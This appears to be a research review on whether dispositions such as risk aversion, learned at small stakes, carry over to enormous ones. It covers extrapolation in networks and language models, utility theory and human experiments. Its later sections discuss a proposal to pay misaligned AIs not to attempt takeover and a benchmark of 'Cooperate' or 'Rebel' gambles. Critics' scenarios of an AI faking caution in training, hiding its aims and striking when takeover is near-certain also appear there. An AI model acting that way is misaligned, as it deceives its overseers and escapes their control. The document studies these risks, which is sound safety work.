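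Lei and Cooper also asked for a description of the pattern in words. Sometimes a model's numerical predictions formed a rising line, but it described the pattern as unclear or even falling. Some of Said and Fischer's participants showed the opposite mismatch, recognizing a curve but not following it in their predictions.

A second study, *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to point towards reversion. Akata and colleagues gave Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral models up to 49 noisy examples of irregular curves. The models' errors came close to those of Gaussian process regression with the correct kernel. The team then calculated which kernel made the models' predictions most probable. For curves with one input, it was usually a rough kernel, under which nearby inputs can have sharply different outputs, whereas people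 tend to expect smooth curves.

A learner that used this rough kernel would quickly revert to its prior mean. With a prior mean of zero and no noise, its prediction at a distance *d* beyond the last example would be the last output times e^(−*d*/ℓ), where ℓ is the kernel's length scale. If ℓ is 8, the prediction is 37 percent of the last output at a distance of 8 and less than 1 percent at 40. But Akata and colleagues tested only inputs inside the range of the examples, and their scoring method favors rough kernels. Even predictions from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel scored better under the rough one. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the straight lines that Lei and Cooper observed.

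Their fine-tuning results are more informative. After further training on smooth curves, a Qwen model's predictions fitted smooth kernels better. Fine-tuning can therefore change which relations a language model tends to predict, and training on one family of relations can change its predictions for others.

*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus to predict a structure's response to strong vibration from its response to weaker vibration. Given only the weaker response, both models made errors nearly the same size as those of linear extrapolation. That fits a bias toward linear extrapolation but doesn't prove one, because two methods can make errors of the same size in different places.

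### Continuing a curve too faithfully

People greatly underestimate exponential growth, while the most capable language models tend to overestimate it. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) showed models the first 60 steps of a simulated epidemic as unlabeled numbers and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. Cases grew exponentially at first, then fell after a public health intervention that the models had not seen.

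More capable models gave worse forecasts for series that grew exponentially and then dropped. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between general capability and forecast accuracy was −0.62, compared with +0.61 for series that grew linearly before a similar drop. The difference came mostly from the high end of the forecasts. More capable models raised their 90th percentile, the value that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten, to follow the exponential curve. A forecaster with people's linear bias would have missed by less.

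The same reversal appeared in real records of measles in the United States between 1928 and 1962. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (a correlation of +0.64) but worse sixteen weeks ahead (−0.42). Anyone choosing a model by its short-range accuracy would have tended to choose one that did worse at long range.

Telling models what the numbers represented improved their forecasts only sometimes. More capable models forecast COVID-19 cases better when told the country and start date, but naming the country did not improve hyperinflation forecasts, even though the models could nearly always identify the crisis when asked. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilize prices, then wrote "But following the trend..." and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high.

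This is a failure to anticipate a change of regime, and no learner could have inferred the date of the intervention from the rising numbers. But it shows that language models do not always have a linear bias, since the more capable ones can recognize a curve and continue it.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) repeated a forecasting experiment in which each value depends partly on the one before. Three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged this dependence almost correctly when forecasting one step ahead, but showed human-like biases when forecasting further ahead.

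### Why writing digits makes a difference

Naim and colleagues trained small transformers on linear relations and found that their outputs leveled off at fixed limits, while language models can continue a line to 10,000. An earlier paper, *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024), suggested that such limits correspond to the largest and smallest values seen in training. Language models have seen far larger numbers, which may partly explain the difference.

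The form of the output also matters. The final normalization in Naim and colleagues' networks limits the predicted number itself, whereas in a language model it limits only the scores for the possible next pieces of text. It doesn't limit the number that the chosen digits spell, and ten digits are enough to write any whole number below ten billion.

The limit does matter for a choice between two words, such as "accept" and "decline", because the probabilities depend directly on the scores. In a model with this architecture, an agent's score for the cautious choice cannot rise forever. The proof does not give the limit's value, which may be too high to make a practical difference.

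Naim and colleagues also tested whether their transformers had learned a rule that works at any size. They multiplied every output in the prompt by the same factor. A network that had learned such a rule would multiply its prediction by that factor too. The predictions grew more slowly than that, even in a network trained without the final normalization. So these networks had not learned a correct rule whose predictions were then limited by the output layer.

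### Learning problems written by a language model

One possible reason that language models, like people, expect rising lines through zero is that such relations are common in the text people write. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* by asking Claude 2 to invent about 10,000 learning problems. For each problem, Claude named two quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, then wrote 20 pairs of values for them.

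About 75 percent of the resulting relations were linear, 12 percent exponential, 7 percent quadratic and 6 percent periodic. The lines mostly had positive slopes and near-zero offsets. This resembles the preference Lucas and colleagues assumed in their model of human learning.

Jagadish and colleagues then trained a separate transformer on these problems. Its average error was 0.53 on rising lines, 0.93 on falling lines and 1.55 on waves, roughly the order of difficulty for people. They also tested it on the task from Kwantes and Neal's experiment, which used a straight line and training inputs from 30 to 70. Its predictions outside that range were too low, especially for small inputs, as people's had been. They were closer to people's than those of a similar network trained on the preferences Lucas and colleagues had written by hand.

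In another experiment, people saw points in the middle of a graph and drew the curve they thought had produced them. The network's mean squared difference from people's drawings was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for the network with handwritten preferences.

These results are good evidence for shared statistics. A learner with no human memory or perception can make human-like errors if it practices on the right mix of problems, and a language model can supply that mix. It is less clear that the mix reflects the world. Claude wrote the values as well as the names, so its bias toward linear relations could have straightened some of them. The prompt also called for outputs predictable from the inputs, which may have favored simple relations. Jagadish and colleagues compared the problems with 60 real datasets, but people had selected those datasets, so they may not reflect the world either.

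The study provides little evidence about whether people and language models share a mechanism. EXAM and Lucas and colleagues' mixture of kernels already reproduce much of people's extrapolation through different processes, so a third model that fits the same answers can't show which process people use. Moreover, when Jagadish and colleagues used language models directly to predict people's responses, the models did worse than the specially trained network, so a language model that generates good problems may not respond to them as people do.

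### How a model represents the size of a number

Whether a line is straight depends on the scale, so it matters how a language model represents size. On a linear scale, 900 is as far from 1,000 as 100 is from 200. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. According to *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025), young children and people with little schooling tend to place numbers on a line logarithmically, and education makes their placement more linear.

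AlQuabeh and colleagues looked for such a line inside six language models. They found the direction along which the models' representations of numbers varied most, then measured the gaps between successive powers of ten. The ratio of each gap to the one before would be 10 on a linear scale and 1 on a logarithmic scale. The ratios they found ran from 0.54 to 1.33, which is close to logarithmic. But the result depends partly on the method. When they used a different method to find the direction that best tracks the numbers themselves, the ratios ran from 1.15 to about 15.

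Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into sentences and measured the distances between all 325 pairs of representations, which avoided having to choose a direction. In the layers of a Llama model where the pattern was clearest, a logarithmic scale explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation in distance, while a linear scale explained 14 to 32 percent. The linear scale never fit better than the logarithmic one in Llama, Mistral or Qwen.

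*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) describes a code that represents each digit separately, as a position on its own circle, like the hour on a clock. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports wave-like codes so similar across families of models that they are largely interchangeable. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) suggests why circles might arise. A model that adds long numbers in blocks of three digits has to find the remainder after dividing by 1,000, and these remainders cycle back to 0 after 999.

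A circular code is useful for exact arithmetic but poor for judging size, since it puts 9 next to 0. A model could well use a circular code for exact digits and another code for approximate size. Cacioli found that the logarithm of a number accounted for 55 to 63 percent of the variation in distance, while its number of digits accounted for only 8 to 15 percent. However, the number of digits is not the same as the circular code, and he never tested for waves because he planned to do so only if the other scales fitted badly.

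*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) further supports a logarithmic code. A linear formula recovered the logarithm of a number almost perfectly from Mistral's internal activity when the number appeared in an artificial sentence, but explained only about half of the variation in the logarithm when the text came from scientific papers.

Even if a model has this scale, it may not use it when it chooses. Cacioli's Mistral model had a logarithmic code but performed at chance when asked which of two ordinary numbers was larger. When he altered Llama's activity along the direction for size, its answers shifted slightly if he made the change in an early layer and hardly at all if he made it in a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest. His models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion weights.

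### From a hundred dollars to 10^100

Suppose training covers prizes from $1 to $100 and a test offers $10^100. On a linear scale, the new prize is 10^98 times the largest one in training, a factor that no experiment could approach. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, $100 is at 2 and $10^100 is at 100, so the increase is only 50-fold. That is still a large extrapolation, but it is much closer to those in existing experiments. Xu and colleagues, for example, tested ReLU networks at up to ten times the training range.

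The scale can even change which pattern a response appears to follow. The score of the cautious agent from the first section rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Plotted in dollars, it rises by about 0.12 per dollar between $1 and $10 but by only about a millionth per dollar between $100,000 and $1 million, which looks like saturation. Exponential growth is also a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a model that continues an epidemic's growth may be doing the same thing as one that continues a straight line.

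Cacioli's evidence stops at 1,000, and an astronomical prize may not fall on the same scale. He found that equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, had less similar representations than different amounts in the same unit. Notation could have a similar effect on sums of money. A billion written out in full has ten digits, while "10^100" has only five, so a model that judged a number by its length could treat the larger prize as the smaller one.

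The table compares the three kinds of learner. For language models, it covers only numerical relations given in the prompt, which may not extend the way dispositions learned in training do.

| Learner | Usual pattern beyond the range | Condition | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Roughly straight line, though some stay flat | One quantity, moderately far out | Strong for groups, weak for individuals |
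| Small ReLU networks | Straight line | Few inputs, larger in size | Strong: theorem and many experiments |
| Small tanh and sigmoid networks | Saturation | One input | Strong: proof |
| Image networks | Reversion | Unfamiliar kinds of image | Fairly strong, with exceptions |
| Small transformers | Saturation | Inputs far larger than in training | Fairly strong for linear and polynomial relations |
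| Language models told the type of relation | Continuation of that type | Inputs up to 10,000 | Weak: six relations |
| Language models shown exponential growth | Continued growth, especially in capable models | Forecasts far ahead | Fairly strong: about 30 models, several datasets |

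## What does conduct at small stakes reveal about conduct at large ones?

Economists have exact formulas for caution about money, so we can calculate how much an agent's small choices imply about its large ones. In their standard account, expected utility theory, every sum of money has a number called its utility, and an agent picks the option with the highest average utility. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the agent is risk-averse, meaning it will accept a lower average payout for more certainty.

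### Putting a price on a gamble

One way to be risk-averse is to have constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

Here *w* is the agent's wealth in dollars, and a larger α makes the agent more cautious. Utility rises quickly at first and then saturates, leveling off just below 1.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed sum that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble. For a CARA agent and a gamble that pays *X*, it is

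CE = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−α*X*)]

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. Take α = 0.01 per dollar and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The average is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684, and −100 × ln 0.684 is about $38. As Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, explain, such an agent prefers the gamble to a sure $37 but prefers a sure $39 to the gamble. Since the gamble pays $50 on average, the agent gives up $12 for certainty.

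The word "constant" means that the agent's caution doesn't depend on how rich it is. Adding *b* dollars to its wealth multiplies every term e^(−α*w*) by the same number, e^(−α*b*). This leaves the order of its options unchanged, so the agent accepts the same bets with $1 in the bank as with $1 million.

### Two agents who agree about $100

A second agent has the power utility *w*^0.716, where *w* is the amount it wins. Its certainty equivalent for an even chance of any prize is 0.5^(1/0.716), or 38 percent, of that prize. For a $100 prize that is $38, the same as for the CARA agent. Someone who offered both agents this one gamble against various guaranteed sums would conclude that they were equally cautious.

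Forethought describes a choice on which the CARA agent and the power agent differ. One option is a 51 percent chance of $394, and the other is a 50 percent chance of a vast sum. Both pay nothing if the gamble fails. For the CARA agent, the first option has an average utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) = 0.5001. The second option's average utility cannot exceed 0.5, because the agent's utility never exceeds 1. The CARA agent therefore takes the chance of $394, even if the other prize is everything in the universe. The power agent takes the second option if its prize exceeds about $405.

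The figure of $394 comes from a simple condition. If the large prize is practically unlimited, a CARA agent prefers a probability *p* of receiving *x* to a probability *q* of the large prize when

*x* > (1/α) ln(*p* / (*p* − *q*))

With *p* = 0.51 and *q* = 0.50, this gives 100 × ln 51, or just over $393. With *p* = 0.60, it gives only $179. If *q* is at least as large as *p*, no sum is enough. So at very high stakes, a CARA agent's choice depends almost entirely on which option is more likely to pay.

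### How much finer testing helps

These two agents are easy to tell apart with a wider variety of small gambles. A 50% chance of $10 is worth about $4.90 to the CARA agent, which is nearly risk-neutral at these stakes, but only $3.80 to the power agent. Given a choice between that gamble and a sure $4.30, the CARA agent gambles and the power agent takes the sure money. So we don't always need large stakes to tell which of two formulas is right.

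But we do need to have listed the right formulas. A third agent could have the same utility as the CARA agent up to $100, and above that have utility that continues in a straight line with the slope it had at $100. The two agents would make the same choice in every gamble with outcomes between $0 and $100, so we couldn't tell them apart by observing more gambles in that range or by measuring more precisely. The table shows what an even chance of various prizes is worth to each agent.

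| Prize | CARA agent | Power agent | CARA up to $100, then a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.88 | $3.80 | $4.88 |
| $100 | $38 | $38 | $38 |
| $1,000 | $69 | $380 | $464 |
| $1 million | $69 | $380,000 | about $500,000 |

The third agent prefers a 50 percent chance of $404 to a 51 percent chance of $394. It is practically risk-neutral over millions of dollars.

It is reasonable to rule out this spliced function because it is more complicated than CARA, but doing so assumes that simpler functions are more likely, which the choices themselves don't support. That assumption is also less safe for neural networks than for economists' formulas. A ReLU network that learned the CARA curve up to $100 would tend to continue it in a straight line, much as the third agent does, while a tanh network would level off.

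### Caution too small to see

An agent can also look less cautious in small gambles than it will be at high stakes. Forethought calculates that an agent with an α of 0.000001, instead of 0.01, is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and an even chance of $2,001. The gamble is worth $1,000.50 on average, so the agent gives up only about 50 cents for certainty.

For gambles that are small compared with 1/α, the amount a CARA agent gives up is close to α/2 times the variance of the payout. For an even chance of a prize *P*, that is α*P*²/8, so the agent gives up a hundred times as much when the prize is ten times larger. This agent gives up about an eighth of a cent with a $100 prize, and a dollar with a prize of about $2,800.

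A tester who gave the CARA agent and a risk-neutral agent thousands of $100 gambles, and measured their certainty equivalents to the nearest cent, would find no meaningful difference between them. But suppose each agent can take a 50 percent chance of a vast sum, and we offer a 51 percent chance of some other payment instead. The CARA agent accepts the offer if the payment is about $3.94 million, while the risk-neutral agent demands more than 98 percent of the vast sum.

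This happens because only the product of α and the prize matters. The agent with α = 0.000001 treats $1 million exactly as the agent with α = 0.01 treats $100. A tester therefore learns little from a negative result at small stakes without knowing roughly at what scale the agent's caution begins.

### Rabin's theorem

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved a theorem that seems to contradict all this, because it derives large-stakes behavior from small-stakes behavior without assuming a particular formula. It requires only that the agent maximizes expected utility, values each extra dollar less than the one before, and refuses a given small gamble at every level of wealth.

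The argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose an agent refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich it is. Gaining $110 must then add less utility than losing $100 would remove, so the average dollar gained is worth less than 10/11 of the average dollar lost. Since each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, the last dollar in the $210 range between the two outcomes is worth at most 10/11 of the first. This holds at every level of wealth, so the value of a dollar falls by at least one eleventh with every further $210.

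Let a dollar at the agent's current wealth be worth one unit. The next $210 can add at most 210 units, the $210 after that at most 191, and so on, so no gain can be worth as much as 210 × 11 = 2,310 units. Losing $210 removes at least 210 units, losing a second $210 removes at least 231 more, and losing eight such amounts removes at least about 2,400 in total. The agent must therefore refuse a 50-50 bet that risks losing $1,680, however large the possible gain.

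The conclusion can be even more extreme with a specific formula. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 refuses an even chance of losing $70 or gaining any amount, because a $70 loss multiplies e^(−α*w*) by e^0.7, which is slightly more than 2. Rabin repeats an example by Hansson, in which a CARA agent is indifferent between $7 for sure and an even chance of winning $21. That agent would prefer the $7 to any lottery with less than about a 38 percent chance of winning (Rabin rounds this to 40), however large the prize.

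Rabin considered these consequences absurd as descriptions of how people behave. Many people turn down small gambles with slightly favorable odds, but hardly anyone would turn down an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining a billion dollars. He concluded that expected utility theory can't explain people's caution over modest sums. A common alternative is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

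Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to many other theories of choice, so giving up expected utility is not enough to avoid the problem.

### Small gambles, large balances

The theorem does not overcome the limits of small-stakes evidence, because its premise is about small gambles across an enormous range of wealth. Someone who observes an agent refuse the gamble with $1,000 in the bank has learned about outcomes near $1,000. To apply the theorem, the observer must also know that the agent would refuse the same gamble with $10,000 in the bank, or $1 billion.

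If an agent's utility depends on its total wealth, a tester can explore the whole utility curve with small gambles by varying how much the agent already has. At a balance of $10,000, a 50% chance of winning another $100 is still worth $38 to the CARA agent, but it is worth $50 to the agent whose utility is linear above $100. If both agents started with nothing, the tester would need to offer larger prizes to find this difference.

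The test fails if the agent considers only possible gains and losses and ignores its balance, as the power agent above does. That agent values the $100 gamble at $38 whatever it has in the bank, just as the CARA agent does, but it still accepts a gamble for a vast sum. The experiments below suggest that people are closer to this case.

### Why anyone would want the absurd result

Forethought proposes making AI systems prefer modest payments to a risky rebellion, and it recommends CARA as the target mainly because of the same conclusion that makes CARA a poor description of people. If an agent's utility has no upper limit, for any payment and any small chance of success there is some prize large enough to outweigh the payment. The power agent would give up a sure $394 for a one-in-a-million chance of about $95 billion. The CARA agent's utility does have an upper limit, so with α = 0.01 it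 values a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large, at no more than about a hundredth of a cent.

Forethought concedes that an agent seems "a little silly" if it prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe, but says such preferences are still consistent. They are consistent in the sense that nobody can exploit them through a series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together guarantee it a loss.

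This reply supports CARA as a goal, but it doesn't show whether an agent trained on small gambles will learn CARA or one of the many functions that resemble it over small sums.

### What people do when the money is real

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Holt and Laury tested how people's caution changes as the sums grow. They gave 212 students and business school faculty ten choices between a safer option, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both options had a 10% chance of paying their higher amount. That chance rose by ten percentage points with each choice, reaching 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person would take the safer option four times and then switch.

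Afterwards, people faced the same ten choices with every payoff multiplied by 20, 50 or 90. In some rounds the large sums were imaginary, and in others the researchers drew one of the ten choices at random and paid the result in cash. At 90 times the original payoffs, the safe option paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9.

The table shows the average number of safe choices. The last two columns show what a CARA function and a power function predict when fitted to the small-stakes result of about five safe choices.

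| Scale of payoffs | Real money | Imaginary money | CARA prediction | Power prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5.2 | | 5 | 5 |
| 20× | 6.0 | 4.9 | 9 | 5 |
| 50× | 6.8 | 5.1 | 9 | 5 |
| 90× | 7.2 | 5.3 | 9 | 5 |

People became more cautious as the real sums grew, but much less than constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) predicts. The power function predicts no change, because multiplying every payoff by the same number multiplies all the utilities equally. An observer who had seen only the small choices could not have used either formula to predict the large ones correctly.

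The CARA function in the table has α = 0.2, which is far more cautious than the agents discussed so far. It implies that an even chance of any sum, however large, is worth about $3.47. To avoid such results, Holt and Laury combined the two formulas:

*U*(*x*) = (1 − e^(−*ax*^(1−*r*))) / *a*

With *r* = 0.269, *a* = 0.029 and an allowance for random errors, this function closely matched people's average choices at all four scales. "Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects" describes it as avoiding absurd caution at high stakes, and it does so over the range of payoffs tested. But the function has an upper limit, so it gives a 50% chance of winning a billion dollars a certainty equivalent of about $77. A formula that works for payoffs from ten cents to $346.50 can still be very wrong beyond that range.

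Of the 150 people who faced real payoffs at 20 times the original scale, 84 made more safe choices than at the small scale, 20 made fewer and the rest made the same number. At the small scale, men made about half a safe choice fewer than women. This difference disappeared at all three larger scales, so it would not have predicted who took more risks with large sums.

At all three scales, people were about as cautious with imaginary money as they were with a few real dollars. Of the 93 people who faced both real and imaginary payoffs at the 20-times scale, 44 were more cautious when the money was real and 7 were less cautious. People apparently couldn't foresee how they would react to large real stakes. Someone who used imaginary gambles to test behavior at larger stakes would have wrongly concluded that caution doesn't depend on the stakes.

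People always made the small choices first, and those who made both kinds of large choice made the imaginary ones before the real ones. This order is a weakness, because practice or the contrast with earlier payoffs might have exaggerated the effect of real money. When people returned to the small choices at the end, their average was again between 5.2 and 5.5, which makes a lasting effect of practice less likely, though some may have wanted to be consistent. Holt and Laury published new data without order effects in 2005.

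The return to small choices is also evidence that people pay little attention to their balance. Of the people who had just won $77, 21 made the same number of safe choices as at the start, 11 made more and 14 made fewer. CARA would explain this, but it would be explained equally well if people considered each gamble separately. The second explanation is more plausible because CARA fails badly when the prizes grow.

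### Fairness, honesty and lost wallets

People can become less likely to refuse unfair treatment as the stakes rise. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. People often reject unfair offers even though it costs them money. Earlier experiments compared stakes such as $10 and $100 and found little difference in how often people rejected unfair offers.

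In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) used much larger stakes and a design that led proposers to make many low offers. The low offers matter because it is hard to learn how people respond to unfair offers when nearly all offers are fair. Responders rejected the same percentage split less often as the stakes rose, and almost never rejected offers at the highest stakes. According to a summary of the paper, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), only one of 24 responders rejected an offer at the highest stakes, and proposers offered smaller shares as the stakes rose.

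One rejection among 24 people is compatible with a true rate as high as about 20 percent, so the exact level is uncertain. The disposition also may not have weakened. Rejecting a fifth of $10 costs $2, while rejecting a fifth of $1,000 costs $200. A person who would always pay up to $5 to punish unfairness, and never more, would reject the first offer and accept the second. Their disposition would seem to vanish if we measured it by the percentage offered, even though it is stable in dollars.

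*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) found that, at least over small sums, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. It combined 90 studies with 44,390 people in 47 countries. In a typical study, people rolled a die in private and received more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody could catch an individual lying, but the researchers could compare a group's reports with what fair dice would produce. On a scale where 0 is the average payoff from honest reports and 1 is the payoff if everyone claims the maximum, the average was 0.234.

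The most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, a 500-fold difference, but this had almost no effect on the score, which is 1 when everyone claims the maximum. Each extra dollar lowered the score by 0.005 in comparisons between studies and raised it by 0.003 in comparisons within the same study. Abeler and colleagues infer that still larger incentives are unlikely to make everyone claim the maximum, which goes further than the data allow. Both slopes are nearly flat up to $50, but extending them to $1,000 gives opposite predictions. If the within-study trend continued in a straight line, the score would reach 1 after an increase of about $255, whereas with the between-study trend it would never reach 1.

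Whether people stay honest at higher stakes depends partly on why they are honest. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, Abeler and colleagues found that people lied less when the researchers could see the true result. Of the many explanations they tested, only those that combined a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest fit the results. In one such model, telling any lie causes a fixed amount of discomfort. If that amount really is fixed, a large enough payment will outweigh it. But if a lie feels worse the more money it brings in, honesty could persist at any stakes.

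*High stakes* adds some evidence that dispositions differ in this respect. Its subtitle describes the effect of larger sums as "a little more cheating, a lot less charity".

*Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) found that people were more likely to try to return a lost wallet when it held more money. The researchers handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at places such as banks, hotels and museums in 40 countries, then recorded whether the staff contacted the owner. Staff did so for 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those containing about $13. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the researchers also used wallets with about $94, the rates were 46 percent with no money, 61 percent with $13 and 72 percent with $94. The economists and members of the public they surveyed did not predict this increase.

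A larger sum in a lost wallet makes keeping it more profitable, but it also makes the loss worse for the owner and the act feel more like theft. In the die-rolling studies, the money usually came from the experimenter, so a larger payoff did not mean greater harm to an identifiable person. That may be why the results diverge, although the settings also differ in many other ways.

| Disposition | Range of stakes | Change as the stakes rose |
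|---|---|---|
| Caution with real gambles | Up to 90 times the original payoffs, $346.50 at most | Stronger |
| Caution with imaginary gambles | The same | Almost none |
| Rejecting unfair offers | Much larger than in earlier experiments | Weaker, close to zero at the top |
| Honest reports of a private result | A few cents to $50 | Almost none |
| Returning a lost wallet | Nothing to about $94 | Stronger |

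Dispositions change in different directions as the stakes rise, so evidence that caution increases is no reason to expect that honesty or fairness will too. The difference between returning wallets and reporting dice rolls suggests that even "honesty" may be too broad to forecast as a single disposition.

### People have met large stakes before

None of these people had learned caution or honesty from small sums alone. The adults in Holt and Laury's experiment had dealt with tuition, rent or salaries, and most people grow up with stories and laws about what happens to people who steal or gamble away a fortune. A prize of $346.50 was unusually large for an experiment, but the participants had handled larger sums in their own lives. Their choices may reflect separate lessons about small and large amounts instead of one lesson extended from small to large.

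The experiments are therefore better evidence about how well an observer can predict large-stakes choices from small ones than about how a learner extrapolates. An economist who knew only the small-stakes choices had to extrapolate, and both standard formulas failed within a 20-fold increase in payoffs. The participants may not have been extrapolating at all. To learn how a disposition acquired only at small stakes carries over to large ones, researchers need to control all of the learners' experience with such choices.

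## Does risk aversion trained on small gambles survive at enormous stakes?

Researchers can choose exactly which gambles to include in a language model's fine-tuning, though they can't control everything a person has learned about money. Two teams investigating the same safety proposal have fine-tuned models on small gambles to test whether the risk aversion learned from them carries over to enormous ones.

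### Paying an AI not to rebel

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill wrote the proposal for the research organization Forethought in June 2026. They consider a misaligned AI, one that pursues a goal its developers did not intend, such as making paperclips. If it openly pursued that goal, its developers would soon modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. Wages it could spend as it liked would give it more to lose.

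The wage an AI would accept depends on its attitude to risk. A risk-neutral AI with a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half the universe. A CARA AI with α = 0.01 would accept the 51 percent chance of $394 described in the last section. If it discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, $394 today is worth about the same as 10 cents a day. An AI with a ten-thousandth of that risk aversion would need about $1,000 a day, which might still be less than its work is worth.

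The deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. An AI that was nearly certain a takeover would succeed would rebel anyway. Forethought hopes that by the time such an AI exists, weaker, paid AIs will have helped make it safe, and it presents risk aversion as one line of defense among several.

Training can't include the choice that matters most, whether to attempt a takeover. A capable AI might also see through offers of pretend money, so developers may have to train it with real sums, small enough to be affordable and safe.

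### Would the caution carry over?

Forethought is cautiously optimistic that risk aversion trained on small gambles will survive at enormous stakes, partly because risk aversion is easy to reward accurately. Trainers can calculate which gamble an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would choose, whereas it is hard to tell whether millions of lines of code follow an instruction. Training also doesn't have to produce one exact disposition. The AI can have any goal as long as it is risk-averse about resources, and many degrees of risk aversion would work.

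The utility function is also simple, and models seem to learn caution quickly. Forethought cites an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to choose cautiously after a single pass through 32 examples. If training can instill caution early, the AI may acquire it before it understands its situation well enough to fake it.

Accurate rewards on small gambles can't distinguish a true CARA agent from the agent in the last section whose utility is linear above $100. Forethought hopes that simplicity will favor CARA, but concedes that it is hard to predict which goals are simple for a neural network. The breadth of the target helps more, because the AI doesn't have to extrapolate the curve exactly as long as it keeps preferring likely, modest pay to unlikely, enormous gains.

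Critics reply that an AI that is already seriously misaligned could fake caution during training, as it could fake any other trait. They also worry that training could make an AI avoid every risk. Such an AI might reject deals as well as rebellion, hide its aims, and act only once a takeover was almost certain to succeed.

Another objection is that an AI may not divide its options into safe and risky ones as its trainers do. Every action has uncertain consequences, and the AI might come to see humans as the risk and takeover as the safe choice. Forethought accepts that a takeover could reduce long-run uncertainty for the AI, but calculates that slightly higher pay would outweigh this. The calculation applies to an AI that already has the intended utility function, so it isn't evidence that training will produce that function.

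### From $100 to 10^100

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) introduces RiskAverseOOD, a benchmark for this question. Developers may train a model only on gambles with prizes up to $100. They can check their progress on a medium tier, with prizes up to $1 million. The final tests are a high tier, with prizes up to $10 million, and an astronomical tier, with prizes up to $10^100.

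Each prompt asks the model to imagine that it is an artificial agent with its own bank account. It has just finished a task, and its creators offer it a choice of gambles as a reward. Dhoot and colleagues reproduce an example from the medium tier, in which the agent has $70,000:

| Option | Chance of a gain | Chance of losing all $70,000 | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 86 percent: $28,000 | 14 percent | +$14,280 |
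| Rebel | 78 percent: $890,000 | 22 percent | +$678,800 |

For a CARA agent with α = 0.01, losing $70,000 is so bad that the sizes of the two gains don't affect its choice, and it picks the option with the smaller chance of that loss. "Cooperate" and "Rebel" are the researchers' labels. The model is given only the probabilities and sums, so a model that picks "Rebel" has only chosen a gamble with a high average payout.

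Prompts in the astronomical tier add a note asking the model to treat huge sums as representing resources, so that 10^70 dollars, for example, can buy 10^60 times as much as $10 billion buys today. Without the note, models tended to point out that such sums far exceed the world economy.

Zhang and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and tried four ways of making it choose cautiously.

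| Method | How it works | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | about 2 percent |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to imitate worked answers | 70 percent |
| Tie training | The same, but in some questions two or three options are exactly equally good | 70 percent |
| Direct preference optimization | The model learns from pairs of answers, with the cautious one marked as better | 52 percent |
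| Activation steering | Researchers leave the weights alone and push the model's internal activity towards caution as it runs | 39 percent |

The increases are large, but the last two rates are hard to interpret. The questions have two to five options, so a model choosing at random could pick the safe one up to half the time, which is too low to explain the 70 percent rate. Preference optimization and steering may have made the model less likely to choose the highest average payout without making it much more cautious.

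A difference of a few points between methods probably means little. An earlier abstract, also titled *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, gives 65 percent for supervised fine-tuning, 67 percent for tie training and 46 percent for preference optimization. It also reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models but better on Llama.

The fifth method trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. The model scored cautious reasoning above both risk-neutral and overly cautious reasoning in 99.6 percent of comparisons, but recognizing the right answer is easier than producing it.

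Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in a smaller and a larger Qwen model, one Gemma model and one Llama model. The training did not significantly reduce Qwen3-8B's score on a test of general knowledge.

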